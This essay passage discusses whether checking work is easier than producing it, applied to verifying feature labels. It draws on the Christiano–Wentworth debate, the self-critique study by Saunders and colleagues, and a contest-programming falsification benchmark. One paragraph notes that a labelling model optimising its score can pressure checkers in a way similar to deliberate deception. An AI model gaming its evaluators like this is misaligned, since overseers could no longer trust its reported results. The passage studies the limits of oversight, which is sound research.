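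People in AI alignment have long disputed whether checking work is easier than producing it, because people hope to delegate research to AI systems and then check the results. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives typical examples of checking being easier. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but checking a solution is trivial. Building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, but anyone can quickly check whether it works.

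Checking a label is more like testing a website than checking a sudoku. A sudoku's rules are all known and any violation is visible in the 81 squares, but there is no list of places where a label might fail. A few minutes of clicking can show that a website works in ordinary use, much as a random sample can for a label, but not that the website is free of bugs.

Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that verification is usually easier than generation. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he suggests that Christiano's underlying intuition is a stronger claim, that verifying solutions is generally easy. In an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that this intuition comes from a biased set of problems. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding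 solutions to these problems is widely believed to be harder than checking them, but only because the class was defined by easy checking. Wentworth's counterexample is computer programs that eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

One reply in the discussion below the post is that a customer who receives a program too complicated to check can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works because many simple programs stop. It works less well for labels. A researcher can reject a vague label and ask for a precise one, but the labeller can't replace the feature with one that is easier to describe.

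Another reply makes a distinction that removes much of the disagreement. It is harder to do something for all inputs than for one, and it is harder to pick out a noteworthy example than to confirm that it is noteworthy. Both can be true at once. Applied to labels, this supports Christiano on confirming a counterexample and Wentworth on establishing that there is none. (The halting problem exaggerates the second difficulty. There are finitely many texts of any given length, so exhaustive checking is possible in principle and merely hopeless in practice.)

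The two sides still disagree about how much checking is enough. Defenders of delegation in the thread say that peer review and fraud investigations are worthwhile even though they miss things. Wentworth's side answers that these look easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that checking becomes hard when somebody is trying to fool the checker. Features don't deceive on purpose, but a labelling model that optimizes for its score can create similar pressure.

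According to another comment in the thread, two faults may each be easy to fix alone but very hard to fix together, as with false positives and false negatives in a medical test. Labels have much the same problem, since narrowing a label after one counterexample may make it miss texts that it used to cover. A searcher may therefore keep reporting single faults, each quickly confirmed and repaired, without the label ever becoming free of faults.

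### Recognising a flaw and pointing it out

Delegated search also depends on whether a model that detects a flaw can also locate it. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared these abilities by having a model write several answers to a task and then selecting the best one in different ways. G is the average quality of the answers without selection. D is the quality of the answer selected using the model's own predictions of whether each answer has a flaw. C is the quality of the answer selected when the model writes critiques, a person rates how serious each valid critique is, and the answer with the mildest faults is chosen. If D is higher than C, the model detects flaws that its critiques fail to describe.

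On summaries, Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques. On addition, alphabetical ordering and reading comprehension, they found the opposite gap, with C above D. They attribute this to a person having checked the critiques and discarded the invalid ones, whereas D had to rely on the model's own imperfect predictions. Searching for counterexamples to a label resembles C because running the network exposes wrong guesses about what the feature does, so a searcher can make many bad proposals to find one good one.

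*Can Language Models Falsify?* made a more direct comparison in 2025, using programming contests. A model received an incorrect solution to a contest problem and had to write an input that makes the solution fail. Human experts had already found such an input for each solution, so an answer always existed. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the solutions, even when it could run code. Yet its contest rating implied that it could solve up to 48% of the same problems from scratch.

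So for that model, finding the flaw in someone else's solution was harder than writing a correct one. This is an exception to the idea that having a correct answer makes counterexamples easy to find. A correct program and a subtly wrong one may differ only on unusual inputs, and comparing the code may not reveal which inputs those are. Two short labels in plain English are much easier to compare. One-shot labels are also cruder than a contest program that fails on a few special cases, and much stronger models have appeared since o3-mini, so a search for faulty labels should succeed far more often than 9% of the time. The contest result is more relevant to labels that have already been revised several times, because their remaining faults are probably as hard to find as those in the contest programs.
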